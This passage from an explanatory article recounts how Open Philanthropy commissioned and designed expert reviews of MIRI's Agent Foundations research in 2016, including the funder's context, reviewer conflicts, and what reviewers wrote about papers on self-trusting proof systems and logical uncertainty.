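# Expert Reviews of AI Alignment Research Commissioned by Funders, 2016 to 2026

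## Why a funder asked outsiders to judge MIRI's research

AI alignment research studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue the goals people intend for them. Private donors paid for much of the early work, and a donor who is not a specialist has to rely on others to judge its quality. In 2016 the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked eight outside academics and four of its own technical advisers to judge recent work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Funders have since tried other ways of having alignment research reviewed, most recently through staged calls for proposals in 2025 and 2026.

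### MIRI and Open Philanthropy

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2016 grant, the institute spent several years mainly drawing attention to the dangers of advanced AI by writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research full time, so by 2016 it had only about three years of work that a technical reviewer could read. It was also small. The research team grew from three people to six during 2015, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016), and donors gave $1,584,109 that year. Its 2016 budget was about $2 million.

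Good Ventures, a private foundation, and GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, created Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made risks from AI one of its priorities. Years of informal conversation with MIRI, which it was about to judge, had contributed to its interest.

GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) also disclosed personal ties between the two organisations. MIRI's former executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had become a research analyst at GiveWell. His successor, Nate Soares, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. GiveWell did not cite these ties as a reason for outside review, but donors elsewhere could easily have doubted a verdict reached only by people with such ties.

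### What the research was about

MIRI released its research agenda, a multi-year programme of linked problems, in December 2014 with six supporting papers. According to a note later added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI named the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second, newer one. An agent here is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and Agent Foundations is the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason and decide.

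*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses chess to explain the reasoning behind MIRI's research. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that would lay out every possible move and reply as a branching tree and work backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build, but it defines what a practical chess program is meant to approximate. Without it, a programmer would have little reason to trust the program's shortcuts. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar foundation for general intelligence.

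MIRI's agenda had three parts. One was about designing agents that tolerate their designers' errors and accept correction, and another was about specifying what an agent should value. The largest, highly reliable agent design (HRAD), seeks complete, principled descriptions of reasoning and decision-making. All the work that Open Philanthropy sent to reviewers in 2016 came from HRAD.

Soares and Fallenstein motivated HRAD with an example from electronics. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the circuit board's tracks into a crude radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the features that seemed relevant would never have led to this solution. Soares and Fallenstein argued that when a system is more capable than its designers,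 good behaviour in tests plus a gut feeling is not enough. Designers also need an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this system should solve it. The account has to wait until such systems exist, but they thought work on the problem statement could start at once.

HRAD covered how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, how it should choose between actions, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. Its remaining topic was logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but take too much computation to work out. For example, the definition of pi determines every digit, but someone who has not computed a distant digit would sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because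 it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs. Such a reasoner would assign probability 1 to the true digit and 0 to the rest.

What should replace that assumption? MIRI worked with two requirements, which Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, illustrated with claims of this sort:

- Probabilities should respect known logical relations. The digit cannot be both 3 and 5, so P(3) + P(5) must be at most 1, even while both claims remain open.
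- Probabilities should respect observed patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner should give 3 and 5 the same probability at a distant place, even without a proof that the two occur equally often.

MIRI found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. MIRI thought splitting the problem this way was probably its most important research advance of the year.

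### Why the usual signs of quality were missing

A funder of ordinary computer science can look at where a group publishes and what others in its field think of it, but MIRI offered little evidence of either kind. MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015) counted seven peer-reviewed papers since early 2014 and acknowledged that MIRI had self-published many of its results. More than once, referees had rejected a paper, commenting that the results were interesting but the AI motivation was too strange. MIRI responded by submitting stripped-down versions and posting the full ones online. As of 2015, MIRI was not submitting four papers in its research agenda's series for peer review because they were overviews with few new results, although one of them, on value learning, had been peer-reviewed by July 2016. An outsider therefore could not tell from MIRI's short publication list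 whether its research was weak or whether journals and conferences had no place for it.

The work also did not belong to any one discipline. It used logic, probability theory and game theory to study questions that specialists in those fields were not asking. Soares considered this part of the case for a research nonprofit, since such problems are "often an awkward fit for academia". MIRI started from ideal methods of inference that no computer can carry out, and it was not looking for practical algorithms. It therefore counted an algorithm whose running time grows doubly exponentially as an advance, because a computer could at least run it in principle. A specialist in algorithms would normally regard that running time as a defect.

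A funder also could not wait to see whether the research proved useful. Soares and Fallenstein thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away and accepted that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant. In the meantime, MIRI judged its progress against its own expectations. For 2015, it reported more progress than expected on logical uncertainty and less than expected on error tolerance.

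That left expert opinion, but there were few experts. MIRI acknowledged this in 2015 and advised donors who wanted a detailed independent assessment to wait a year or two for academia to catch up. Robert Wiblin, who shared MIRI's concern about AI, was less willing to wait. In *Let's conduct a survey on the quality of MIRI's implementation*, Wiblin (2016) wrote that giving to MIRI was "partly an act of faith" for anyone without the technical background. He proposed a confidential survey of 10 to 20 people, including current and former MIRI staff, people at related organisations, and largely unconnected researchers in mathematics and computer science. He thought it would take 100 to 300 hours of work.

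One commenter on Wiblin's post thought reviewers would be hard to select, because the typical computer science professor had probably never heard of MIRI's work, and the people who had followed it closely had likely found the idea attractive already. This seems to me the hardest obstacle, because more effort or money would not remove it.

 A funder could pay a newcomer to study the agenda from scratch, but the newcomer would then learn most of it from MIRI.

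### Progress and relevance

Open Philanthropy assessed the research on progress and relevance. Progress meant how far the work went toward solving the problems in MIRI's agenda, and how hard that was to do. Relevance meant how much solving those problems would reduce the risk from advanced AI.

Suppose someone finds a single method that meets both requirements on logical uncertainty. A logician can check the proof and say whether it was difficult, but the proof does not show that the method will make future AI safer. The theory could be correct and deep but no help if engineers build powerful systems by trial and error and never use it. A problem may also be vital to safety while the people working on it make no progress. A grant for the research is worth making on its merits only if the problem is reasonably important to safety and the work on it is reasonably good.

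The questions also require different expertise, since judging progress requires knowing the mathematics and judging relevance requires a view of how AI will develop and what could go wrong. Open Philanthropy therefore asked the outside academics only about progress, and asked its own advisers about both.

Soares and Fallenstein had argued on general grounds that the research was relevant. They chose problems that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system. They conceded that decision theory and logical uncertainty struck some people as generic AI theory. They answered that a theory of reliable reasoning might help anyone build intelligent systems, but would help most with building aligned ones.

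In practice the two questions are hard to separate. Replying to Wiblin, a member of MIRI explained that the institute had not yet reached any of its main targets, so an evaluator would have to understand why its smaller results were steps towards them. The member said this usually meant explaining why the targets mattered, because a result's purpose determines which shortcuts are acceptable in reaching it. The member also said they would lose confidence in MIRI's approach if the next four years brought no concrete progress towards its five-year goal, a formal account of ideal learning for an agent that is part of its own environment.

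### Two earlier attempts at judgement

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, had examined MIRI in May 2012, when it was still called the Singularity Institute. He posted his critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), on Less Wrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. It became the most-upvoted article in the site's history, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*. His three main objections all concerned relevance.

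The institute hoped to give a powerful AI a provably "Friendly" goal, one in harmony with what humans want. Karnofsky thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, because a small error would be fatal and nobody could experiment first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, one that works as a tool. Google Maps ranks routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user, and he saw no reason why a far more intelligent program could not work the same way. Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was so specific that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals had a more than 90% chance of proving irrelevant or unimportant.

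He was just as critical of the organisation itself, which he found had few impressive endorsements, published little per person and had not agreed to any clear measures by which it could be judged. He also brought up the theft of $118,803 in a year when the institute's budget was $541,080. He suggested that it seek tests it could fail, such as winning over prominent experts or producing a commercially viable invention.

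Karnofsky said little about the quality of technical results, and there were few to discuss. Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, conceded that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. One improvement he listed was that the institute would have more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. By 2016 the institute had an agenda and a set of papers, so a reviewer could also ask about progress. Karnofsky was by then executive director of Open Philanthropy, and its grant write-up mainly expressed his judgements and those of two other people.

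The other attempt was a competition held by the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, which invited proposals in January 2015 for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. It offered about $6 million, the first part of a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk. According to the institute's *AI grant results* (2015), about 300 applicants requested a total of about $100 million. After a first round of expert review, the institute invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals. In late June, a panel chose 37 teams to fund.

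Open Philanthropy took part in the selection. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, sat on the review panel, and it added $1,186,000 after concluding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. MIRI won $250,000 over three years for Agent Foundations, and said this was the fourth-largest project grant.

Experts had already looked at Agent Foundations and approved. But a panel that judges proposals has an easier task than a reviewer who judges an agenda by its results. The panel only needs to rank the plans against each other, and it can support several different approaches. GiveWell welcomed the breadth of the proposals because it thought it was too early to know which directions would matter. A reviewer of MIRI's results had no rival group to compare MIRI with, and nobody had an absolute standard for how much half a dozen people should achieve in three years on problems that hardly anyone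 else had tried.

Judging proposals also has a weakness, because researchers may not do what they proposed. A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy had become more concerned about applicants who nominally addressed safety while continuing work they would have done anyway. It examined the first-year reports of eight projects that had been below the funding cutoff until it offered money, and judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Reading finished work guards against such relabelling if the reader understands the work.

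MIRI's award from the competition came to about $83,000 a year for one project. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering up to $1.5 million a year, about eighteen times as much, in general support for the whole organisation.

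## How the 2016 review was designed

Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI mainly by asking people to read individual papers closely. Nick Beckstead, its program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, focused on the research agenda.

### Choosing the work

At Beckstead's request, MIRI sent results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy listed five:

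- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, shows how a theorem prover can reason about proofs in its own logic.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, defines what it means to estimate the answer to a hard computation as well as limited time allows.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three co-authors, gives mathematical claims probabilities that respect known logical relations.
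- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor, gives a method for learning patterns in the results of computations when some results arrive very late.
- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, combines the advantages of Garrabrant's two earlier methods.

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured papers by newer staff. It was considering a larger grant that would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, so it wanted to know what another recruit was likely to contribute. Garrabrant, the lead author of two of the papers, had joined MIRI's staff only after August 2015. But Soares or Fallenstein, who wrote the agenda, worked on three of the four papers, so the selection did not test recruits' work alone. Open Philanthropy also avoided older work because MIRI might have done some of it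 with Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who would be reviewing the papers.

Every result except *Proof-Producing Reflection* was about logical uncertainty. None dealt mainly with HRAD's questions about choosing actions or modelling the world. Reviews of these papers were therefore incomplete evidence for Open Philanthropy's conclusion that progress on Agent Foundations as a whole had been limited.

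Soares's five were slightly different. He counted *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as one result, because MIRI was mostly interested in the apparent conflict between their methods. That left room for *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, which is about agents that learn to predict one another. Such an agent can learn if its starting beliefs give some probability to how the others actually behave. This "grain of truth" is hard to guarantee when the others are just as complex and are trying to predict the agent too.

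Open Philanthropy left this paper out. In a forum discussion that autumn, MIRI said only that the paper "didn't meet other criteria" the funder was interested in. One of those criteria may have involved the concern about Christiano, since he had co-written *Reflective Oracles*, an earlier paper that MIRI grouped with this one as a single result. The omission probably hurt MIRI. The paper had appeared at a leading AI conference, it was the only one MIRI submitted that was meant to appeal to academics, and Soares expected outsiders to like it better than the papers they were given.

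Separating the other two papers also had a drawback. The external form for each covered one method on its own, and Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither method was especially compelling alone. Both forms appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The form for *Asymptotic Convergence* links to a MIRI blog post explaining how the two papers fit together, but the form for *Inductive Coherence* does not.

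MIRI had few papers to choose from, having released only ten on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016. A critic who replied to MIRI in the forum still thought it should have sent the papers academics would rate highest, since the quality of its technical work was an ongoing concern. Soares said that had he been choosing for technical impressiveness, he might have picked the grain of truth paper and one by Andrew Critch instead of Garrabrant's two.

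Logical induction had no external review because there was no paper to send and MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the result confidential. MIRI presented it in person to Dewey and Christiano, who each wrote a review. The outside academics reviewed the two papers that had led to logical induction but did not see the result itself, which MIRI (2016) considered more significant than those papers.

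### Dividing the questions

Soares later published an email in which Beckstead explained that external reviewers would judge whether the arguments were reasonable and whether the results were new. They would also judge how hard the results were to get and how significant they were for improving the understanding of reasoning, rather than for reducing AI risk.

The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. They would first judge how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit. They would then judge how useful further work of this kind would be for addressing AI risk, taking the agenda's merit into account.

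The split made sense because an expert in online learning has no special insight into AI risk. But it also divided the job of judging progress between two groups. The academics could say how hard a theorem was without knowing whether it mattered to the agenda, and the advisers could not always check the mathematics. Both advisers who reviewed *Proof-Producing Reflection* wrote that they were not well qualified to judge its technical quality.

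### Asking MIRI for predictions

In the same email, Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews. He wanted separate probabilities of "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is" for the external reviewers, the advisers on progress and the advisers on importance for AI risk. He also asked which verdicts MIRI thought someone without its background knowledge should treat as meaningful, and what MIRI would do instead if it thought the exercise was a waste of time. Soares sent back predictions for each of the four papers.

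Getting MIRI's predictions before the reviews was a sensible precaution that took little effort, because MIRI could not then easily make up a new excuse after seeing a bad review. But a prediction of bad reviews can itself be an excuse, and the funder still has to decide whether to accept it.

The predictions also led to a misunderstanding. Soares had warned that some of the papers were unlikely to impress outsiders. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy took this to mean that the external reviews would be weak evidence but the internal ones would still be informative. Soares had meant that the papers themselves were weak evidence of MIRI's technical output, and that even the advisers would need to discuss the details with MIRI. He was surprised when the internal reviews carried significant weight in the grant decision, and Open Philanthropy was surprised by his reaction. Beckstead had asked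 a question that could have prevented this, but Soares's published reply consists almost entirely of probabilities and the reasons for them.

### The review forms

The form for external reviewers resembled the one a journal sends to referees. Reviewers had to write a summary, then comment on novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity. They also had to name other groups that were working on similar questions or were well placed to do so, which would help a funder that did not know the field.

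The most unusual question was how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results. Open Philanthropy asked reviewers to answer by saying who could do it and how long it would take. Its examples ranged from a case where a graduate student in the reviewer's department could make comparable progress in about a month to one where only a few people in the field could do so with six months of work.

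A professor who supervises students can probably answer this question more reliably than they could give a score out of ten, and a funder with no mathematics can understand the answer. However, the question assumes that the student is already working on the right problem. MIRI said the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* took less than a week, and that the impressive part was Garrabrant's realising what needed to be proved. It accepted that the funder's question was reasonable, because it is much harder to judge in hindsight how difficult an idea was to have than how difficult the proof was to write out.

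Three of the five external reviews that Open Philanthropy published include an estimate of the difficulty. *Inductive Coherence* has no estimate because one reviewer skipped the question and the other felt unable to judge.

The advisers' form made novelty, quality and difficulty optional and marked significance as "most important". It led the adviser through an argument:

1. What obstacle to safe AI does MIRI think this work could help overcome?
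2. Is the obstacle real and important?
3. If it is real, how much do these results do about it?
4. Are other approaches or other people better placed to overcome it?
5. How might the work turn out to be relevant, or irrelevant, to the safety of future machine learning systems?
6. How promising is it compared with other approaches to safe AI?

The third question is well designed, because an adviser who thought the obstacle was imaginary could still give MIRI credit for progress against it. The first was harder to answer from the papers, so the advisers were to some extent judging their own reconstruction of MIRI's case. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* found that neither the paper nor MIRI's blog post explained its relevance to safety, and the one who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence* had to guess MIRI's reasons.

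The fifth question was about machine learning systems, so it also relied on an assumption that MIRI disputed. Soares hoped that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first. Advisers could mention that possibility, and some did consider very different kinds of AI, but they had to go beyond the question's wording to do so.

### Reviewers and reviews

Two advisers reviewed each of the four papers. Three of the papers also had two external reviews each. *Proof-Producing Reflection* had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background.

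| Work | External reviews | Reviews by advisers or staff | Reviews made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 9 |

Open Philanthropy said it commissioned eight external reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and MIRI gave the same figures. But there are seven external reviews, and neither organization explained the difference.

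Each paper had one or two outside reviewers, so a single reviewer's taste could matter a great deal. The advisers' opinions were also not fully independent. The published internal review of *Asymptotic Convergence* includes an update that the adviser wrote after talking to other reviewers.

The reviewers had conflicts of interest that could have biased them for or against MIRI. The review excluded Christiano's joint work with MIRI, so he did not assess his own research, but he still assessed that of his former collaborators. Dewey had also worked with MIRI, so the only two people who assessed logical induction for the funder both had ties to the institute. But all four advisers had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper proposing safety research on machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work of that kind. To answer the form's question about how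 MIRI's research compared with other approaches, the advisers had to compare it with one of their own. The only possible conflict Open Philanthropy discussed was Christiano's connection to MIRI. It could hardly have avoided conflicts altogether, since almost anyone who knew enough about AI risk to judge relevance already had a view on what research to do.

### Dewey's study and the closing meeting

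Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and in particular whether it could make advanced AI safer. He had many conversations with MIRI's staff. This part of the process was the best suited to evaluating an agenda, because he could ask how the results were supposed to fit together, beyond what the papers said. It also depended heavily on how well MIRI explained itself. Soares later said that he had handled Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process, and that this had wasted a lot of time.

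Once the reviews were in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the technical advisers met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research. Open Philanthropy listed no external reviewers or MIRI staff among the participants, so the group had the academics' opinions only in writing, and nobody from MIRI was there to correct a misreading.

Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much research output the papers represented in total. The answer depended largely on how difficult the work was. The academics had been recruited to judge difficulty, but each had been asked about only one paper, so none could assess the total. The advisers had a broader view but understood some of the mathematics less well. In 2017 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had "had difficulty evaluating the technical quality" of MIRI's research.

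### Anonymity and publication

Open Philanthropy published the external reviews of the three completed papers without the reviewers' names. Anonymity makes it easier for reviewers to be blunt, as several were, but it also prevents readers from checking their expertise or whether they have a stake in the subject. One reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* disclosed working on a related topic, but readers cannot tell what that work was. The advisers had less protection, because Open Philanthropy named all four and withheld only who wrote which review. Three of them agreed to publication on those terms, which probably explains why one internal review is missing for each of Garrabrant's papers.

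The reviews of *Optimal Predictors* were not published because the paper was still a draft. Open Philanthropy described them as very mixed, so publishing them might have shown how experts could disagree about the same piece of MIRI's work.

In September 2016 Soares published a reply to 24 excerpts from the reviews. Readers could compare the criticisms with MIRI's answers, and MIRI clarified a proof in which one reviewer had found gaps. The published exchange ends with that reply, so readers cannot tell whether Soares's answers would have changed any reviewer's mind. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave only its main conclusions about the agenda and left the detailed reasoning for later. An outsider could check much of what the reviewers thought of three papers, but not what Dewey had learned in his 100 hours or how people at the meeting had weighed it.

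## What the reviewers wrote about the three published papers

The nine published reviews cover one paper about a proof system that reasons about itself and two papers about logical uncertainty. The reviewers admired the first as technical work and were mostly unimpressed by the other two. No adviser thought any of the three was an especially promising way to make AI safer.

### *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*

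*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) illustrates its problem with an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a newer version. A careful system would install an update only if it came with a proof that the update was safe. That proof is useful only if everything the system can prove is true. The system therefore needs a reflection principle, "if X is provable, then X", for the same logic in which it checks proofs.

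Kurt Gödel's 1931 work explains why a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove, for every statement X, that if X is provable then X is true. When X is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, this principle amounts to "0 = 1 is not provable". That is a claim that the logic is consistent, since an inconsistent logic proves everything. Gödel showed that such a logic cannot prove its own consistency. He built a sentence G that is true exactly when the logic does not prove G. If the logic proved G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So a consistent logic does not prove G. This argument can be carried out within the logic, so if the logic could prove its own consistency, it could also prove that G is not provable and therefore prove G, which a consistent logic cannot do.

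A stronger logic can still prove that a weaker one is sound, meaning that whatever the weaker one proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in HOL4, a program for checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They used the logic, which they called "outer HOL", to reason about "inner HOL", a description of the same logic as a mathematical object. Kumar and other colleagues had already shown that whatever inner HOL proves holds in every model of it, meaning every mathematical structure that fits its rules. Fallenstein and Kumar's software builds one model in which each statement means the same as the matching statement of outer HOL. If inner HOL proves a statement, it holds in this model, so the matching statement is true in outer HOL.

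The model needs a very large infinite set, so the two authors assumed one whose size set theorists call a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a set is larger than the set of whole numbers. It is also larger than any set made by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by merging smaller sets when there are fewer of them than it has members.

With one such assumption, outer HOL can trust inner HOL, but inner HOL cannot extend the same trust any further. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assumed n + 1 inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last, which lets outer HOL trust proofs in an inner HOL that assumes n of them. Three cardinals are enough for three updates in a row: the original system trusts a proof that assumes two, the next version trusts a proof that assumes one, and the version after that trusts a proof that assumes none. The number doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because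 each update must come with a single proof that, for every n, if n such cardinals exist, the new version and its successors stay safe through n updates. The same requirement works at every step because each update uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover.

In the reviews that Open Philanthropy published, the external reviewer of this paper called the result an important milestone. Logicians already knew that a system needs layers to check its own proofs, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this in Coq, another proof assistant. The reviewer thought the connection to software that updates itself was new, as was working machinery for any number of layers. The reviewer estimated that roughly 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both mathematical logic and programming at a level that few people reach in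 either. One of those 20 could probably finish the implementation in well under a year of full-time work, but it was harder to estimate how long the design decisions would take.

The reviewer also noted that the authors had not tried the method on any actual self-updating program, and did not seem to have built a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which such a program would need. The reviewer favoured supporting a follow-on project, but wanted it to focus on a case study whose benefits would be clear to expert software developers who had never used a proof assistant.

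MIRI's *New paper* (2015) had already announced that the next step was to build toy agents inside HOL that reason in this way. Nine months later Soares agreed with the reviewer's account and reported that progress was slow because HOL itself needed development first. He said MIRI wanted to find out what goes wrong when someone turns the theory into code, and to encourage the people who make verification tools to handle systems that change themselves. He stressed that it did not intend to build practical AI out of theorem provers. The first aim had some support, since writing the software had exposed difficulties that the earlier theory had not, mostly in how HOL handles statements that apply to many types of object at once.

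Both advisers who reviewed the paper thought it made progress on its problem but doubted that the problem would ever arise. One expected future AI systems to judge their own reliability from experience, much as humans do, and saw no sign that anyone would understand the systems' reasoning well enough to prove strong claims about it. This adviser rated the work "fairly typical" of safety research and found its assumptions somewhat less plausible than those behind other proposals, but thought the case for its relevance was stronger if those assumptions were granted. The other adviser thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual".

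The second adviser also thought there were easier solutions. An agent could start with enough reflection axioms for any chosen number of generations, or it could improve only certain parts of itself under weak conditions. Soares answered that MIRI had tried the second, modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He accepted that giving an agent a finite amount of self-trust works in a sense, but said MIRI hoped to learn about the gap in theories of reasoning that causes self-reference to fail, rather than to get a particular agent running. He also answered the point that real systems will use heuristics, saying that a heuristic that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either.

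He agreed with the first adviser that people would probably not prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that humans more or less trust their own reasoning without such proof. He guessed that he and the adviser disagreed about how hard it would be to align smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, a question that reading this paper more carefully could not have settled.

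### *Inductive Coherence*

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from what logicians call a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences. Such an assignment gives every theorem probability 1, and if two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. No computer program can produce a coherent assignment, but a program can approach one in stages. As the number of stages grows, the probabilities it gives to sentences should settle towards a coherent assignment.

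This requirement is very weak on its own. Suppose a computation will take a year. M could give probability 0.9 to "the output is odd" and also 0.9 to "the output is even" for the whole year, then switch to 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one when the result arrives. Its probabilities would have the right limit even though they weren't sensible before the result arrived.

To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues considered endless lists of sentences f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that some program can write out quickly, in time polynomial in n. They then put conditions on M(n, fₙ), the estimate that M gives for the nth sentence at the nth stage. Because each stage brings a new sentence, M cannot simply wait for proofs, which may grow longer far faster than M can search for them. They call M inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

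- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a list provably implies the next, M(n, fₙ) settles down to some value.
- If there are three lists, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, their probabilities approach a sum of 1.

The third condition is the most important. If one list consists of theorems and the other two repeat a contradiction, then at every stage it is provable that exactly one of the three sentences is true. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so M(n, fₙ) must approach 1. M's probabilities therefore approach 1 on any list of theorems that a fast program can generate, including theorems whose proofs M is still far from being able to find.

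The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the conditions. It draws random programs, treats their output as claims, and keeps each program's claims if they do not seem to contradict those already kept. The probability of f is the chance that f is among the kept claims. At stage n the algorithm uses 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits each, or 4ⁿ bits in total. Computing the probability exactly by brute force requires going through every combination of those bits, which is 16 combinations at stage 1, 65,536 at stage 2 and about 18 billion billion at stage 3.

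The first external reviewer, whose comments Open Philanthropy published in full, wrote that the theorems seemed correct and the writing was clear, but did not find the results particularly interesting. The reviewer saw no reason to care about these conditions over others, and asked in particular why anyone's estimates should converge along a list in which each sentence implies the next. The running time was doubly exponential, and the reviewer guessed that any similar scheme would be about as slow. The reviewer also asked what the limiting probability would mean for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and saw no obvious way to include a decision maker's prior beliefs.

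The reviewer also objected that someone in a hurry would have to stop at a small n, and that probably no algorithm could tell how close M(n, f) then was to its limit. The reviewer was right that no algorithm could. If one could recognise when M(n, f) had come within a quarter of its limit, anyone could increase n until that happened and check the estimate, which would be above one half for every theorem and below one half for every sentence that the axioms refute. This would mechanically separate provable sentences from refutable ones, which logicians have long known to be impossible for arithmetic. But the same argument applies to every program that approaches coherent probabilities, so it is an objection to guarantees about the limit in general rather than to these three conditions in particular.

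The reviewer wanted the authors to compare their work with a 1960s theory of language learning "in the limit". Computer scientists had largely replaced that theory with Leslie Valiant's model, in which a learner must find an approximately correct answer from a limited number of examples. The comparison suggests that this reviewer would have found an approach like Valiant's more useful.

Soares replied only to this reviewer's closing remark that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". He said MIRI deliberately chose questions that do not suit established methods, hoping that some of them are neglected without being especially hard. He addressed the running time in a reply to someone else, but he never explained why these conditions were the right ones. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) comes closest to an answer.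 Without a theory to guide them, MIRI's researchers used intuition to pick properties that seemed desirable, then investigated which were possible. That is a reasonable way to begin, but it gives a sceptic with different intuitions little reason to care about the properties they picked.

The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but added that others might feel differently. The reviewer thought the paper's goal was to give a probability of about one in ten to the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7, while making the probabilities of all ten digits add up to 1. Inductive coherence ensures only that the probabilities add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that they had no reason to expect it to give the one-in-ten probability, and referred to separate work for that. The reviewer was therefore partly judging the paper against a goal they had not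 claimed to reach, though the misunderstanding is easy to forgive, since anyone who wanted a theory of logical uncertainty would want both properties.

This reviewer also asked for natural examples in which the new algorithm gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and gave one. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, includes infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods treat each of these as independent of the others. If each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that the first hundred were all true would be about 0.003%, and the chance for the whole infinite set would be zero. A reasoner who gives the axioms probability zero cannot then ask what follows from them. The new algorithm can avoid this because one short random program may write out all the axioms together.

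The adviser whose review is public found the paper much better written than the average conference submission, but thought it did little for safety. Recognising more patterns makes a reasoner more powerful, but the adviser did not see why it would make one safer. The adviser argued that a system that misses a pattern may be harmless if it is suitably unsure. An inductively coherent system, however, may at any given stage be certain of something it has not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The definition of inductive coherence does allow such unproved certainty, and this is probably the most serious criticism of the paper as safety research.

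The adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of more promising work. It corrects a known fault in Q-learning, a popular way to train systems by reward that systematically overestimates how good situations are. Soares thought such research worthwhile but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. The adviser's overall rating was between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual", though they said it was very possible they had misjudged the result.

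### *Asymptotic Convergence*

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) concerns the one-in-ten probability for a distant digit. It describes a learner that uses the results of small computations to predict the results of larger ones. Larger computations take longer to finish, so the delay before a prediction can be checked grows without limit. The learner has access to a set of forecasters and must work out which to follow.

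Researchers usually measure success at such tasks by regret. This is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of whichever forecaster turns out, in hindsight, to have done best:

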